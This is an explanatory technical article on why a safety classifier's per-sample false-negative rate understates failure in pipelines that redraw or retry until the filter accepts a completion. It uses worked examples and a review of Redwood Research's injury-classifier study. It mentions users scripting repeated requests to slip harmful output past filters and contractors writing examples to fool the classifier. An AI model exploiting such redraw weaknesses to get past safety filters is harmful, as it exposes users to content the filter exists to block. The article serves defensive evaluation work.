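# Per-sample error rates and system-level failure in AI pipelines that sample repeatedly and filter with a classifier

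## What does a classifier's false-negative rate measure?

A language model is a program that continues or answers a text given by a user, called the *prompt*. Its output is called a *completion*. Most systems generate completions by sampling, which means that at each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt submitted twice therefore usually produces two different completions, and one may be harmful even when the other is not. Many developers therefore place a second model, a classifier, between the language model and the user to block harmful completions.

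Developers usually rate a classifier that filters completions by its false-negative rate, the share of harmful completions it lets through. If the rate is 1%, a system that samples once and then either shows the completion or refuses will fail on at most about one prompt in a hundred. But many systems sample again after a rejection, or let the user ask again, and a system like this can fail on some prompts nearly every time with the same classifier.

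### Scores and thresholds

A classifier of this kind outputs a score rather than a label of "harmful" or "harmless". The score is typically between 0 and 1, and is higher for completions that look more harmful. The developer picks a *threshold*, and the system rejects completions that score above it and accepts the rest. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025), a study of filters around a small open model, includes a setting that replaces any completion scoring 0.5 or more with a canned refusal.

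A classifier's threshold doesn't have to be one half. The system in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) takes three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, and a completion counts as harmful if it introduces a physical injury to a character. The final classifier's threshold was 0.0018, so even a faint suggestion of injury was enough for it to reject a sentence.

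Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. Google's beginner lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter, which throws away fewer legitimate emails but lets more spam through as the threshold rises. The lesson also warns against defaulting to a threshold of 0.5 when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or when one class is rare. Both conditions usually hold for harmful completions. An error rate therefore describes a classifier at one particular threshold, and Google makes the same point about accuracy and related metrics. A false-negative rate on its own is nearly worthless, because a classifier that rejects everything has a false-negative rate of zero.

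### Ten thousand completions

The *harm probability*, p, is the chance that a completion sampled from a given prompt is harmful, before any filtering. The *false-negative rate*, m, is the share of harmful completions that the classifier accepts. The *false-positive rate*, a, is the share of harmless completions that it rejects. The harm probability depends on the prompt and the language model, while m and a depend on the classifier, its threshold, and the set of completions used to measure them.

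Suppose a developer samples 10,000 completions from many prompts and has a judge (a person or another model) decide which are harmful. The judge finds 100. The classifier has m = 1% and a = 5%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1 | 9,405 | 9,406 |
| Rejected | 99 | 495 | 594 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The false-negative rate, m, is the probability that the classifier accepts a completion given that it is harmful. The first column shows that it accepted 1 of the 100 harmful completions, so m is 1%. That completion is also the only harmful one among the 9,406 accepted completions in the first row, so the probability that a completion is harmful given that the classifier accepted it is about 0.011%.

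The harmful share of accepted completions can also change while m stays the same. If 5,000 of the 10,000 completions are harmful, the same classifier accepts 50 harmful completions and 4,750 harmless ones. The harmful share is then 50 in 4,800, or a little over 1%, which is about a hundred times the earlier share.

Of the 594 rejections in the second row, 495, or five in six, are false alarms. A developer who refuses after each rejection therefore turns away many people with innocent requests. Much of the appeal of sampling again is that it can avoid these refusals.

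The 5% is only an illustration, and rates in working systems can be much lower or higher. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. That rate counts refusals among all requests, so it is not exactly a, but the two should be close if nearly all the traffic is harmless. The final classifier of Ziegler and colleagues rejected 24.5% of harmless completions, which they could tolerate because their system draws another completion when the classifier rejects one.

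### What the pooled rate leaves out

To measure m, the developer takes a set of labelled completions and divides the number of harmful ones the classifier accepted by the total number of harmful ones. Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 story excerpts, each with one sampled sentence. People labelled 2,447 of these as injurious, and the final classifier missed 2, so m was about 0.08%. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from MLCommons, applies the same idea to the models that grade its test responses. It reports their "false-safe rate", which is how often a grader passes a response that violates the policy.

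This is a sensible way to compare classifiers, but it depends on the judge, whose own mistakes start to matter when error rates are very low. In the story experiment, two people labelled every test item and a third settled disputes. The first two disagreed on 391 items, while the classifier missed 2. Automatic judges also make mistakes. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a keyword detector recorded a refusal when the model had answered a harmless question about pineapples joining political parties.

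The larger problem is that the count pools all prompts together. Suppose the 10,000 completions in the table came from 100 prompts, with 100 completions each. Every prompt might have produced exactly one harmful completion, so that p is around 1% for each. Alternatively, one prompt might always produce harmful completions while the other 99 never do. The developer would fill in the same table and report the same m in both cases.

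One completion in a hundred is harmful, and the classifier misses one harmful completion in a hundred. A system that samples once per prompt therefore shows harm on about one prompt in 10,000 on average, whether the harm is spread evenly across prompts or comes entirely from one prompt in a hundred. A system that redraws until the classifier accepts a completion also fails on about one prompt in 10,000 when harm is spread evenly. But when one prompt in a hundred produces all the harm, every completion for that prompt is harmful, so the system redraws until the classifier misses one, and it fails on one prompt in a hundred.

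A test set with a single completion for each prompt, like the story data, cannot distinguish these cases. An injurious sentence gets the same label whether its excerpt made injury unlikely or nearly inevitable.

The rates may also vary from prompt to prompt. The evidence here is about false positives, which are common enough to break down by topic. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier Anthropic paper, the false-positive rate was 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder set. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests a detector that flags harmful prompts. With one version of the Llama model, the detector wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts on average, but 5.3% of a set of general instructions and none of the coding or grade-school mathematics problems. When a varies this much, m is unlikely to be the same for every prompt. But 2 misses in 2,447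 are too few to break down by topic, so a developer with a very good classifier may not know which prompts it handles badly.

The pooled rate also doesn't reflect how many times the system draws. At the thresholds Ziegler and colleagues chose, the same classifiers rejected about 25% of random completions but 50–60% of those proposed while the system was redrawing. The rates differ because the system draws again after each rejection, so a disproportionate share of the completions the classifier checks come from difficult prompts. An error rate measured with one completion per prompt therefore describes an easier workload than the one the classifier handles in use.

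A system's false-negative rate also depends on what it does after a classifier rejects a sample, which may not be to refuse. In a two-stage design that Anthropic describes, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. The first stage can tolerate more false positives because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. A harmful completion gets through if the first classifier misses it, or if the first flags it and the second clears it, so neither classifier's m is the m of the pair.

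Some failures involve no classification error. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, for developers using OpenAI models on Azure, explains that if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. Any harmful content in that completion reaches the application but is not counted in m. *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (2024) argues more generally that a reliable classifier is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable system, because the classifier is often only one of several components.

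### Four pipelines around one classifier

The simplest pipeline draws one completion and either accepts it or refuses. For example, a customer-service chatbot might show the customer an apology if the classifier rejects the reply. The Azure filter supports this design. It checks the prompt and then the completion, and a blocked completion ordinarily comes back with no content. Microsoft leaves the next step to the developer and calls it "application specific".

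*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* reports results for a pipeline whose filter screens every prompt and reviews the completion when the prompt's score is in an intermediate range. Without the filter, the model answered 527 of 720 prompts labeled harmful. With the filter, 17 were answered, while refusals of safe prompts rose from 3 to 27 out of 250. The 17 in 720 is a result for the whole system, reflecting the language model's own refusals as well as the filter's decisions, so it is closer to what a developer needs to know than the classifier's false-negative rate, m. It applies to one pass through the system.

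A *redraw pipeline* samples completions for one prompt until the classifier accepts one, then serves it. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. The story writer, for example, discards candidates that are too violent without telling the user, who only wants the next sentence. The *retry cap*, K, is the maximum number of draws. Ziegler and colleagues set it at 100, and their system output nothing if the classifier rejected every draw.

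Commercial systems can also retry with a different model. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* describes how a request that a safety classifier declines can go automatically to another model, from a list of up to three that the developer chooses. If all of them decline, the refusal stands. As in a redraw pipeline, a rejection leads to another attempt, but here p changes with the model and Anthropic sets each model's safeguards separately.

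With *repeated attempts*, a user submits the same request many times and sees every completion that the classifier accepts. The user may simply want a better poem. But someone seeking dangerous instructions may automate the requests with a script and needs only one success, even if the system draws a single completion each time and correctly refuses nearly every request. Anthropic evidently expects this behaviour, since it charges for some refusals that arrive before any output and says it does so to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge applies in categories where the company measures few false positives, so that few innocent users pay it.

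The last pipeline draws a fixed number of completions, n, and keeps the one with the lowest harm score. A homework helper for children might draw eight answers to each question and show the one that looks safest. Microsoft gives examples in which a single call requests three completions and the filter checks each one separately, so an application can easily choose among several candidates. In its pure form, this pipeline needs no threshold and always serves a completion, so m is undefined until someone picks a threshold.

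Suppose all four pipelines receive the bad prompt from the earlier example, whose completions are all harmful, and use a classifier that misses 1% of them. Suppose also, for now, that the classifier's mistakes on different draws are independent. The first pipeline serves a harmful completion 1% of the time. The redraw pipeline, with no retry cap, serves one every time, after about 100 draws on average. A user who makes 100 separate attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful completion. The pipeline that keeps the best-scored of n completions serves a harmful one every time, because every candidate is harmful.

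Few real prompts are this extreme, and the independence assumption may well be false. In practice, the differences between the four failure rates depend on how p varies across the prompts people send, whether the classifier repeats its mistakes, and how many draws the system or the user gets. A developer can't determine any of these from m alone, so they need to work out what else to measure and how to combine it with m into a failure rate for the whole system.

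## Why does redrawing until the classifier accepts fail most on the most dangerous prompts?

When the classifier rejects a completion, the system draws another from the same prompt, and the model is just as likely to produce a harmful one as before. This hardly matters for an ordinary prompt, because the next completion is almost certainly harmless. But if nearly all of a prompt's completions are harmful, the next one probably is too. The system keeps drawing until the classifier either accepts a harmless completion or misses a harmful one. If harmless completions are rarer than misses, the system usually returns a harmful completion.

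The *served failure rate* is the share of prompts for which the system ends up serving a harmful completion. It is easiest to calculate if the system redraws without limit, the draws are independent, and m and a are the same for every prompt. Working systems probably break all three assumptions. A system with a retry cap serves nothing on some prompts, and a classifier may repeat its mistakes or miss more harm on some prompts than on others. But most of the problem already appears in the simple case.

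### The failure rate for one prompt

Take a prompt with p = 0.9 and the classifier from the earlier example, with m = 1% and a = 5%. Out of 1,000 completions, about 900 are harmful, and the classifier accepts 9 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 100 harmless ones. So 9 of the 104 accepted completions, or 8.7%, are harmful.

The system serves only the first completion that passes. Because every draw comes from the same model and prompt and goes through the same check, that completion is as likely to be harmful as any other that passes. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses this property in a safety filter that checks each step of a text as the model writes it. The first candidate to pass is an exact sample from the model's distribution restricted to candidates that pass.

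The same calculation works for any prompt. A draw is harmful and accepted with probability pm, and harmless and accepted with probability (1 − p)(1 − a). Bayes' rule gives the probability that a completion is harmful once we know that the classifier accepted it, which is the first of these divided by their sum:

F(p) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − a))

In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the equivalent formula for a language model that answers a question repeatedly until a verifier accepts an answer. They reverse the labels used here by treating a correct answer as the positive case, so their false positives are wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which correspond to missed harm here. The theory held up when they compared its predictions with measured accuracy on individual grade-school maths questions.

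The denominator of F(p) is the probability that the classifier accepts a given draw. The average number of draws until it accepts one is the reciprocal of that probability, so F(p) equals pm times that average. The table compares the redraw pipeline with one that draws once and refuses if the classifier rejects the draw.

| Harm probability p | Failure rate with one draw | Average draws until acceptance | Failure rate with unlimited redraws, F(p) |
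|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 1.1 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.1 | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 9.6 | 8.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.99% | 52 | 51% |
| 0.999 | 0.999% | 91 | 91% |
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 100% |

Redrawing can push the failure rate above m, which is the most it can be with a single draw, however dangerous the prompt. If a developer takes m = 1% to mean that the system fails 1% of the time, they will be about right for a prompt that produces harmful output half the time, too pessimistic for safer prompts, and far too optimistic for more dangerous ones.

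The last row shows the bad prompt from the earlier example, where the first completion the classifier accepts has to be a false negative. A better classifier only delays this. If m were 0.01%, the system would take 10,000 draws on average instead of 100, but it would still serve a harmful completion.

Redrawing can fail even when p is below 1 and a harmless completion would eventually turn up. The pipeline stops at the first acceptance, so a harmless completion has to be drawn and accepted before the classifier misses a harmful one. At p = 0.999, the classifier accepts a harmless completion about once in 1,050 draws and a harmful one about once in 100. *SafeSpec* (2026) describes a system that responds to a low safety score by drawing several candidates for the next step of a text and keeping the safest. Drawing more candidates makes finding a safe continuation more likely, provided that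 such a continuation has some probability above zero. The system can also go back to an earlier step and make the model reconsider the intent of the request, which makes a safe continuation more likely on each draw and so lowers p. For prompts near the bottom of the table, even a modest reduction in p greatly reduces the chance that a harmful completion gets through.

Drawing more candidates before choosing doesn't change the average share of accepted candidates that are harmful. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this for a system that draws a fixed number of answers and picks at random among those a verifier accepts. As the number of answers grows, the chance of submitting a correct one rises towards a ceiling equal to the share of accepted answers that are correct, because the verifier is more likely to accept at least one.

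### What the filter does to the odds

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, meaning the number of harmful completions for each harmless one. At p = 0.9 the odds are 9 to 1. Dividing F(p) by 1 − F(p) gives

F / (1 − F) = p / (1 − p) × m / (1 − a)

The filter therefore multiplies the odds of harm by m/(1 − a), whatever the prompt. This is a likelihood ratio, which doctors also use to work out how much a test result should change their estimate that a patient is ill. In this example, the ratio is 0.01/0.95, or 1/95. At p = 0.01, the odds fall from 1 in 99 to 1 in 9,405, which matches the one harmful completion in 9,406 accepted in the earlier table. At p = 0.99, they fall from 99 to 1 to 99 to 95, so the served completion is slightly more likely to be harmful than not.

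Dividing the odds by 95 helps a lot, but a prompt's odds have no upper limit. They rise about tenfold between p = 0.99 and p = 0.999, and tenfold again by p = 0.9999. To bring F down to 1% at p = 0.99, the filter would have to divide the odds by about 9,800. If a stays at 5%, that requires a false-negative rate of roughly one in 10,000.

The odds form also implies that a stricter threshold helps a redraw pipeline only if it reduces the ratio m/(1 − a). Lowering the threshold reduces m but also raises a. Suppose a stricter threshold halves m to 0.5% but also halves the share of harmless completions that pass, from 95% to 47.5%. The ratio is still 1/95, so F(p) is unchanged for every prompt, and the system just draws twice as many completions on average. In a pipeline that draws once and refuses if the classifier rejects, the same change would halve the failure rate.

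In practice m often falls faster than 1 − a, and then a stricter threshold does help. How much it can help depends on how well the classifier separates harmful from harmless completions at its strictest settings. Dorner and colleagues show that this separation determines accuracy in the limit of many draws, and that performance at a lenient threshold generally can't predict it. Two verifiers in their experiments performed about equally with few draws but diverged as the number of draws grew. A developer who runs a redraw pipeline at a strict threshold therefore has to test it at that threshold.

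### Why the average prompt is misleading

A developer usually cares about the failure rate across all the prompts a system receives, rather than for a single prompt. Putting the average harm probability into F(p) underestimates this rate whenever prompts differ in harm probability and the classifier does better than chance.

The reason is the shape of F(p). Its slope at any point is

F′(p) = m(1 − a) / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − a))²

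The expression in the brackets is again the probability of acceptance. If m is below 1 − a, meaning the classifier accepts harmless completions more often than harmful ones, this probability falls as p rises. The slope therefore increases with p, so the curve is convex. With the example classifier, the slope is 1/95 at p = 0 and 95 at p = 1. Raising p from 0 to 0.01 adds about 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate, while raising it from 0.99 to 1 adds 49 points.

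By Jensen's inequality, the average of the values on a convex curve is at least as large as the value at the average. For example, if one prompt never produces harm and another always does, their average p is 0.5, and F(0.5) is about 1%. But the system fails on one of the two prompts, so its served failure rate is 50%. On a graph, the straight line joining the curve's ends passes well above its middle.

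The curve never rises above this line, so the served failure rate can't exceed the average p, which is the failure rate with no filter. The two cases from the earlier example, where the average p is 1%, are the extremes. The served failure rate is 0.011% when all prompts are alike and 1% when each prompt produces harm either always or never.

Differences between prompts also have a large effect in real data. Iyengar reports that a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers competition math problems correctly 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them at least once. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The curve for "solved at least once" bends the opposite way from F(p), so using the average here overstates the model's success. In both cases, the mistake is to replace a varied set of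 prompts with a typical one.

### Ten million prompts of two kinds

In a hypothetical population where 99% of prompts are ordinary, with p = 0.001, and 1% are dangerous, with p = 0.99, the average p is about 1.1%. The table shows results for ten million prompts with the same classifier, using either a single completion for each prompt or unlimited redraws.

| | Ordinary prompts | Dangerous prompts | All prompts |
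|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 9,900,000 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Harmful completions, one draw each | 9,900 | 99,000 | 108,900 |
| Completions accepted | 9,395,694 | 1,940 | 9,397,634 |
| Accepted completions that are harmful | 99 | 990 | 1,089 |
| Harmful completions served after redrawing | 104 | 51,031 | 51,135 |

A developer who draws one completion per prompt and pools the accepted ones will find that 1,089 out of about 9.4 million are harmful, or 0.012%. F(p) at the average p gives the same rate. But the redraw pipeline serves a harmful completion on 51,135 of the ten million prompts, or 0.51%, about 44 times the pooled rate. Nearly all of those failures are on dangerous prompts.

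The two figures differ because they weight the prompts differently. In the pooled count, a prompt contributes only if the classifier accepts its completion. Dangerous prompts make up 1% of the population but account for only 1,940 of the accepted completions, or about 0.02%. The more reliably the classifier rejects their completions, the less these prompts affect the pooled figure. The redraw pipeline eventually serves one completion for every prompt, so completions for dangerous prompts make up 1% of what it serves, and slightly more than half of that 1% are harmful.

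A developer can correct the pooled figure by weighting each accepted completion by one divided by its prompt's probability of acceptance. The weight is about 1.05 for an ordinary prompt and 52 for a dangerous one. The 1,940 accepted completions from dangerous prompts then count as 100,000, and the harmful share becomes the correct 0.51%. Ziegler and colleagues used this correction for their story writer. They pointed out that the uncorrected share would be too low if the classifier missed more injuries on prompts where injury was more likely. In the two-group example, the uncorrected share is 44 times too low even though m is the same for every prompt, so variation in p is enough to cause the error.

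### What a rejection reveals about the prompt

Each draw is independent of the last, so on any one prompt the tenth draw is exactly as likely to be harmful as the first. Redrawing makes things worse because it changes the mix of prompts still waiting for an acceptable completion. Most ordinary prompts leave after one draw, while most of the dangerous ones stay. The next table follows the same ten million prompts draw by draw.

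| Draw | Prompts still waiting | Share of them that are dangerous | Harmful share of completions accepted on this draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 1% | 0.012% |
| 2 | 602,366 | 16% | 0.20% |
| 3 | 121,847 | 79% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 95,601 | 99% | 30% |

After three rejections, the prompt is almost certainly dangerous. The harmful share of accepted completions keeps rising towards 51%, which is F(0.99). About 98% of failures come after at least one rejection, so a pipeline that refused after the first rejection would have avoided them. As with the story writer, the sorting also raises the rejection rate, in this example from 6% on first draws to 36% over all draws.

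Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed the same pattern in programming. They had language models write programs repeatedly until one passed a set of unit tests, which automatically check a program's output on particular inputs. They then used more thorough tests to find wrong programs that had passed. The share of wrong programs among those that passed increased with the number of attempts. This surprised them at first, since each attempt is independent of the earlier ones, but they traced it to the mix of tasks. Most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model, and the easy ones usually produced a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts were mostly on hard tasks.

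Their paper models tasks as either easy or hard, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones, and 42% of tasks are hard. The tests pass every correct program and reject three quarters of the wrong ones. The probability that a task is hard therefore rises from 42% to 83% after one rejection, and to 97% after two.

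However, errors build up much faster for some models than for others. Stroebl and colleagues found a steep rise for Llama 3.1 70B and a much more gradual one for the Code Llama and Command models, and could not find an intuitive reason for the difference. The two-group model predicts that errors will rise when tasks differ, but how fast they rise depends on how the tasks are distributed, which has to be measured.

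*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) provides some evidence from human marking in mathematics. The study grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed before a verifier accepted an answer. Human experts then re-marked a random sample of the accepted answers and found a higher share of wrong answers for problems that had needed more attempts. Language models re-marking the same answers found fewer of the errors than the experts did. In safety work, developers often use a model to judge whether a completion was harmful. If the judge tends to miss the same completions as the classifier, it will undercount failures on the prompts that needed the most draws.

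Programming and mathematics are only analogies for harm, because a wrong answer to a hard problem is usually a failed attempt at a correct one, while a harmful completion may be what the user asked for. But the argument relies on the data only to show that prompts differ in how often they produce a bad completion and that the filter sometimes passes one.

### When the gap disappears

If every prompt has the same p, however high, the pooled share and the served failure rate are equal, because no group of prompts is under-represented among the accepted completions. For example, if every prompt had p = 0.99, both would be 51%, and the developer would notice the problem straight away.

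The gap is also negligible when every p is small. Near zero, F(p) is almost a straight line, close to p × m/(1 − a), and averaging over a straight line introduces no error. With the example classifier, if no prompt has a p above 0.1, the served failure rate is at most about 11% higher than the pooled share. For instance, if the pooled share is 0.010%, the served failure rate is at most about 0.011%.

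A small *average* p does not keep the served failure rate close to the pooled share. In the two-group population, the average is about 1%, and the gap between the two rates comes entirely from the 1% of prompts with p near 1. The size of the gap depends heavily on how near 1 they are. If the dangerous prompts had p = 0.9 instead of 0.99, the served failure rate would be 0.088%, about 8 times the pooled share. If they had p = 1, it would be 1.0%, about 86 times the pooled share. The pooled share would stay between 0.010% and 0.012% in all of these cases, so a developer watching it would see almost no change while the system's failure rate rose more than tenfold.

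All these figures use the same m and a for every prompt, but a real filter's rates may vary between prompts. Iyengar found that language models' accuracy in judging maths answers depended on the problem's difficulty, and that forecasts that used a single pooled accuracy went wrong. The formula for F(p) still works for an individual prompt if m and a are the classifier's rates on that prompt. If the classifier misses 5% of harmful completions on the dangerous prompts instead of 1%, F(0.99) rises from 51% to 84%.

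## What did the measurement of a working redraw system find?

The worked examples so far use invented populations of prompts, so they don't show how large the effect is in a real system. Ziegler and colleagues measured it in their story writer and presented the results in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They built the story writer at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, as practice for systems in which a single failure would be a catastrophe. Injuries in fan fiction stood in for catastrophic failures because people without special training can recognise them and the task is easy enough for small models.

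### How the story writer redraws

The language model is GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the team trained further on fan fiction. The classifier is about a ninth of that size. The team trained four versions of it, each on 166,210 labelled examples. The baseline was trained only on story prompts and sampled completions. For the later versions, the team replaced some of these with harder examples. They first used examples that contractors wrote to fool the classifier, then added machine paraphrases of those, and finally added examples that contractors wrote with software assistance.

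The team set each threshold as strictly as the quality of the stories allowed. To measure quality, contractors compared filtered and unfiltered completions of the same prompt, and a score of 50% meant no preference on average. The team chose the lowest threshold that kept the 95% lower bound on this score above 48%. In the final check, the four filtered systems scored between 49.2% and 49.6%, so the filter barely reduced the quality of the stories.

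The published counts imply that the baseline classifier, at its threshold, rejected 27% of randomly sampled completions. A pipeline that refused after one rejection would therefore have left 27% of prompts without a next sentence. With up to 100 draws per prompt, only 4 prompts in 5,000 were left without one. The final classifier rejected 26% of completions, and 13 prompts in 5,000 were left without a next sentence after up to 100 draws.

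The rejection rate rose to 50–60% once the system started redrawing, which means an average of 2 to 2.5 draws per prompt. About 1.4 would be enough if the classifier accepted completions equally often for every prompt. A minority of prompts used most of the extra draws. With the final classifier, the 13 prompts in 5,000 that used up all 100 draws would account for about a tenth of all draws.

The classifier accepted completions much more often for some prompts than for others, and differences in harm probability explain only part of this. Of the baseline's roughly 27,300 rejections on the test set, about 24,900 were false alarms. Some of the prompts that never got an accepted completion lead towards an injury, such as one in which a minotaur charges at the narrator. Others list the ingredients of a potion or explain what determines eye colour, and for these the classifier was probably rejecting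 harmless sentences. A long run of rejections in the story writer is therefore weaker evidence that a prompt is dangerous than it was in the earlier two-group example, where three rejections made it almost certain because every prompt was assumed to have the same false-positive rate.

### Estimating the failure rate from random completions

The team wanted to know how often the redraw system serves an injurious completion, but their test set had only one randomly sampled and labelled completion for each of its 100,033 prompts.

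In the August 2022 podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that the team had already collected these labels when they realised that the usual error rates didn't answer their question. Collecting new labels for the completions that each of the four systems served would have taken four times as many, so they decided to use the data they already had.

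The raw fraction of accepted completions that are harmful gives too little weight to prompts whose completions the classifier often rejects. The team corrected for this, as described earlier, by weighting each accepted completion by the inverse of its prompt's acceptance probability.

They estimated that probability by sampling 100 further completions for the prompt, running the classifier on them and taking the share it accepted. No person had to read these completions, so the step was cheap compared with labelling. The estimated failure rate is then

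total weight of accepted injurious completions / total weight of all accepted completions

The paper's formula sums over the whole test set, but it only makes sense if the sum is limited to completions the classifier accepted. Otherwise, every injurious completion that the classifier caught would count as a failure.

Suppose a test set has 900 quiet scenes, for which the classifier accepts 90% of completions, and 100 fight scenes, for which it accepts 10%. With one completion per scene, it accepts 810 from the quiet scenes and 10 from the fights. If one of those 10 is a missed injury, the plain share is 1 in 820, or 0.12%. With weights, each accepted fight completion counts as 10 and each quiet one as about 1.11, so the estimate is 10 out of a total weight of 1,000, or 1%. This is correct for this data, because fights make up a tenth of the prompts and a tenth of the accepted fight completions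 are injurious. If the miss had come from a quiet scene instead, the weighted estimate would be 0.11%, slightly below the plain share.

The two-group example showed that the plain share can be too low even without the correlation between harm probability and missed injuries that Ziegler and colleagues mention. A formula shows when this happens. Write q for a prompt's acceptance probability and F for the harmful share of its accepted completions. Then

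plain share − served failure rate = Cov(F, q) / average q

The covariance is negative, and the plain share is too low, when F tends to be high on prompts where q is low. If m and a are the same for every prompt and the classifier does better than chance, this always happens when p varies, because a higher p raises F and lowers q. With a real classifier, the prompts where it rejects many samples may be mostly harmless, like the potion recipe. F may then be low where q is low, and the plain share could be too high.

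### A small correction based on two or three errors

The table gives the results for all four classifiers, with the plain shares calculated from the published counts. For example, the baseline accepted 74.5% of the 97,586 harmless completions, or about 72,700, and 2 misses among those is a share of 2.8 in 100,000.

| Classifier | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Harmless completions rejected | Plain share of accepted that are injurious, per 100,000 | Weighted failure rate, per 100,000 | 95% interval, per 100,000 |
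|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0 to 7.0 |
| With hand-written examples | 3 | 27.0% | 4.2 | 4.9 | 0 to 10.0 |
| With paraphrases added | 2 | 27.8% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 to 8.0 |
| With tool-assisted examples added | 2 | 24.5% | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0 to 5.6 |

Without a filter, about 2.4% of completions contained an injury. With the baseline classifier, the estimated failure rate was 0.003% (3.0 × 10⁻⁵). Weighting made little difference to the estimates. It raised the baseline's failure rate by about a tenth and those of the next two classifiers by somewhat more, and lowered the final classifier's by about a fifth. In the invented two-group population, the same correction changed the estimate by a factor of 44.

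The correction was small because the misses the team found were on easy prompts. The weights of all accepted completions should add up to roughly the number of prompts, about 100,000, so an estimate of 3.0 in 100,000 means the baseline's two misses had a combined weight of about 3. That is typical of prompts where the classifier accepts around two thirds of completions. For the final classifier, the combined weight was about 2.2 and the acceptance rate around nine tenths. A pipeline that drew once and refused after a rejection would have shown an injury on 2 of the 100,033 prompts with either classifier. On these estimates, redrawing with the baseline raised that to about 3, but it also let the pipeline answer nearly all of the 27% of prompts it would otherwise have refused.

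The estimate is very uncertain, though. The team calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the prompts at random, allowing repeats, and recalculating the failure rate each time. With only two misses, about 14% of the resampled sets contain neither, so the interval reaches down to zero. The four intervals also overlap almost completely, and the order of the classifiers in the table isn't meaningful.

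The upper ends of the intervals are less trustworthy than the lower ends, because bootstrapping can only reuse errors already in the data. The weights in the sample ranged from 1 to 100. Ziegler and colleagues warn that they probably missed a few false negatives with large weights, which would make the true failure rate substantially higher.

A hypothetical case shows how much higher it could be. Suppose that 100 of the 100,033 prompts always lead to an injury, and that the classifier accepts 1% of their completions. With one completion per prompt, the test set would contain one of these accepted injuries on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. But the redraw system, with its cap of 100 draws, would serve an injury on about 63 of the 100 prompts. Those failures alone would put its failure rate at about 20 times the baseline's published rate.

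The published figures don't rule this out. Prompts like these would use up all 100 draws about twice in every 5,000 prompts, and the baseline system ran out of draws four times. They would also barely change the pooled false-negative rate, because they would add only about one extra miss and account for only 100 of the 2,447 injurious completions.

If the one expected miss did appear in the test set, its weight of about 100 would raise the estimate from a few failures per 100,000 to more than 100, so the result depends on a single completion. The higher figure would be too high because the weight ignores the retry cap, and the paper notes that the estimator is slightly biased for reasons like this. If the team had labelled 100,000 completions served by the redraw system, that sample would have contained about 63 of these failures. Reusing the random completions saved a lot of labelling, but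 it removed most of the chance of seeing failures on the prompts that need the most draws.

The study therefore shows only that the correction was small for the errors the team happened to catch. It doesn't show that the correction is small for the system as a whole, or that redrawing is safe in general. It also didn't measure how the probability of harm varied between prompts. The 100 further completions show how often the classifier accepted a completion for each prompt, but they have no human labels, so they can't distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones whose completions the classifier often rejects.

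### What counted as an injury

The classifiers often missed the same completions, so the nine misses in the table involve only four different ones. All four classifiers missed a sentence that tells a character to go on remembering "your past life", which the researchers thought technically implied a death but was far from a direct description of one. They considered only one of the four completions a clear injury. It mentions a new character who had died, and the final classifier caught it. Besides the "past life" sentence, the final classifier missed only a remark that someone "didn't look so good" last time, and the researchers pointed out that he might have been drunk.

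At this level of reliability, the failure rate depends heavily on what the judge counts as an injury. A judge who counted only the clear case would find one failure for the baseline and none for the final classifier. The test set's labellers couldn't mark a completion as "Unsure" because of a miscommunication between the team and the company that supplied the labels. Ziegler told Filan that he wished the team had scored the system on a narrow definition of injury and trained the classifier on a wider one, which would have left a margin of safety.

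He also said the team had accidentally sorted the stories alphabetically before choosing some to train the language model on, so the model learned largely from fan fiction about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler agreed that the measured rates might therefore cover only a particular kind of injury.

### Redwood's later reassessment

The lab soon became less positive about the project. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, from September 2022, says the team originally aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and that they fell well short. They still found failures just by sampling at random, and the additional training hadn't reduced these failures. They also regretted the tone of their first announcement, which they now thought was misleading about how much they had achieved.

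The additional training did make the classifier somewhat harder to fool deliberately. Contractors took about twice as long to find an example that fooled the final classifier as to find one that fooled the baseline. The random test set did not show this difference, since both classifiers missed two injuries.

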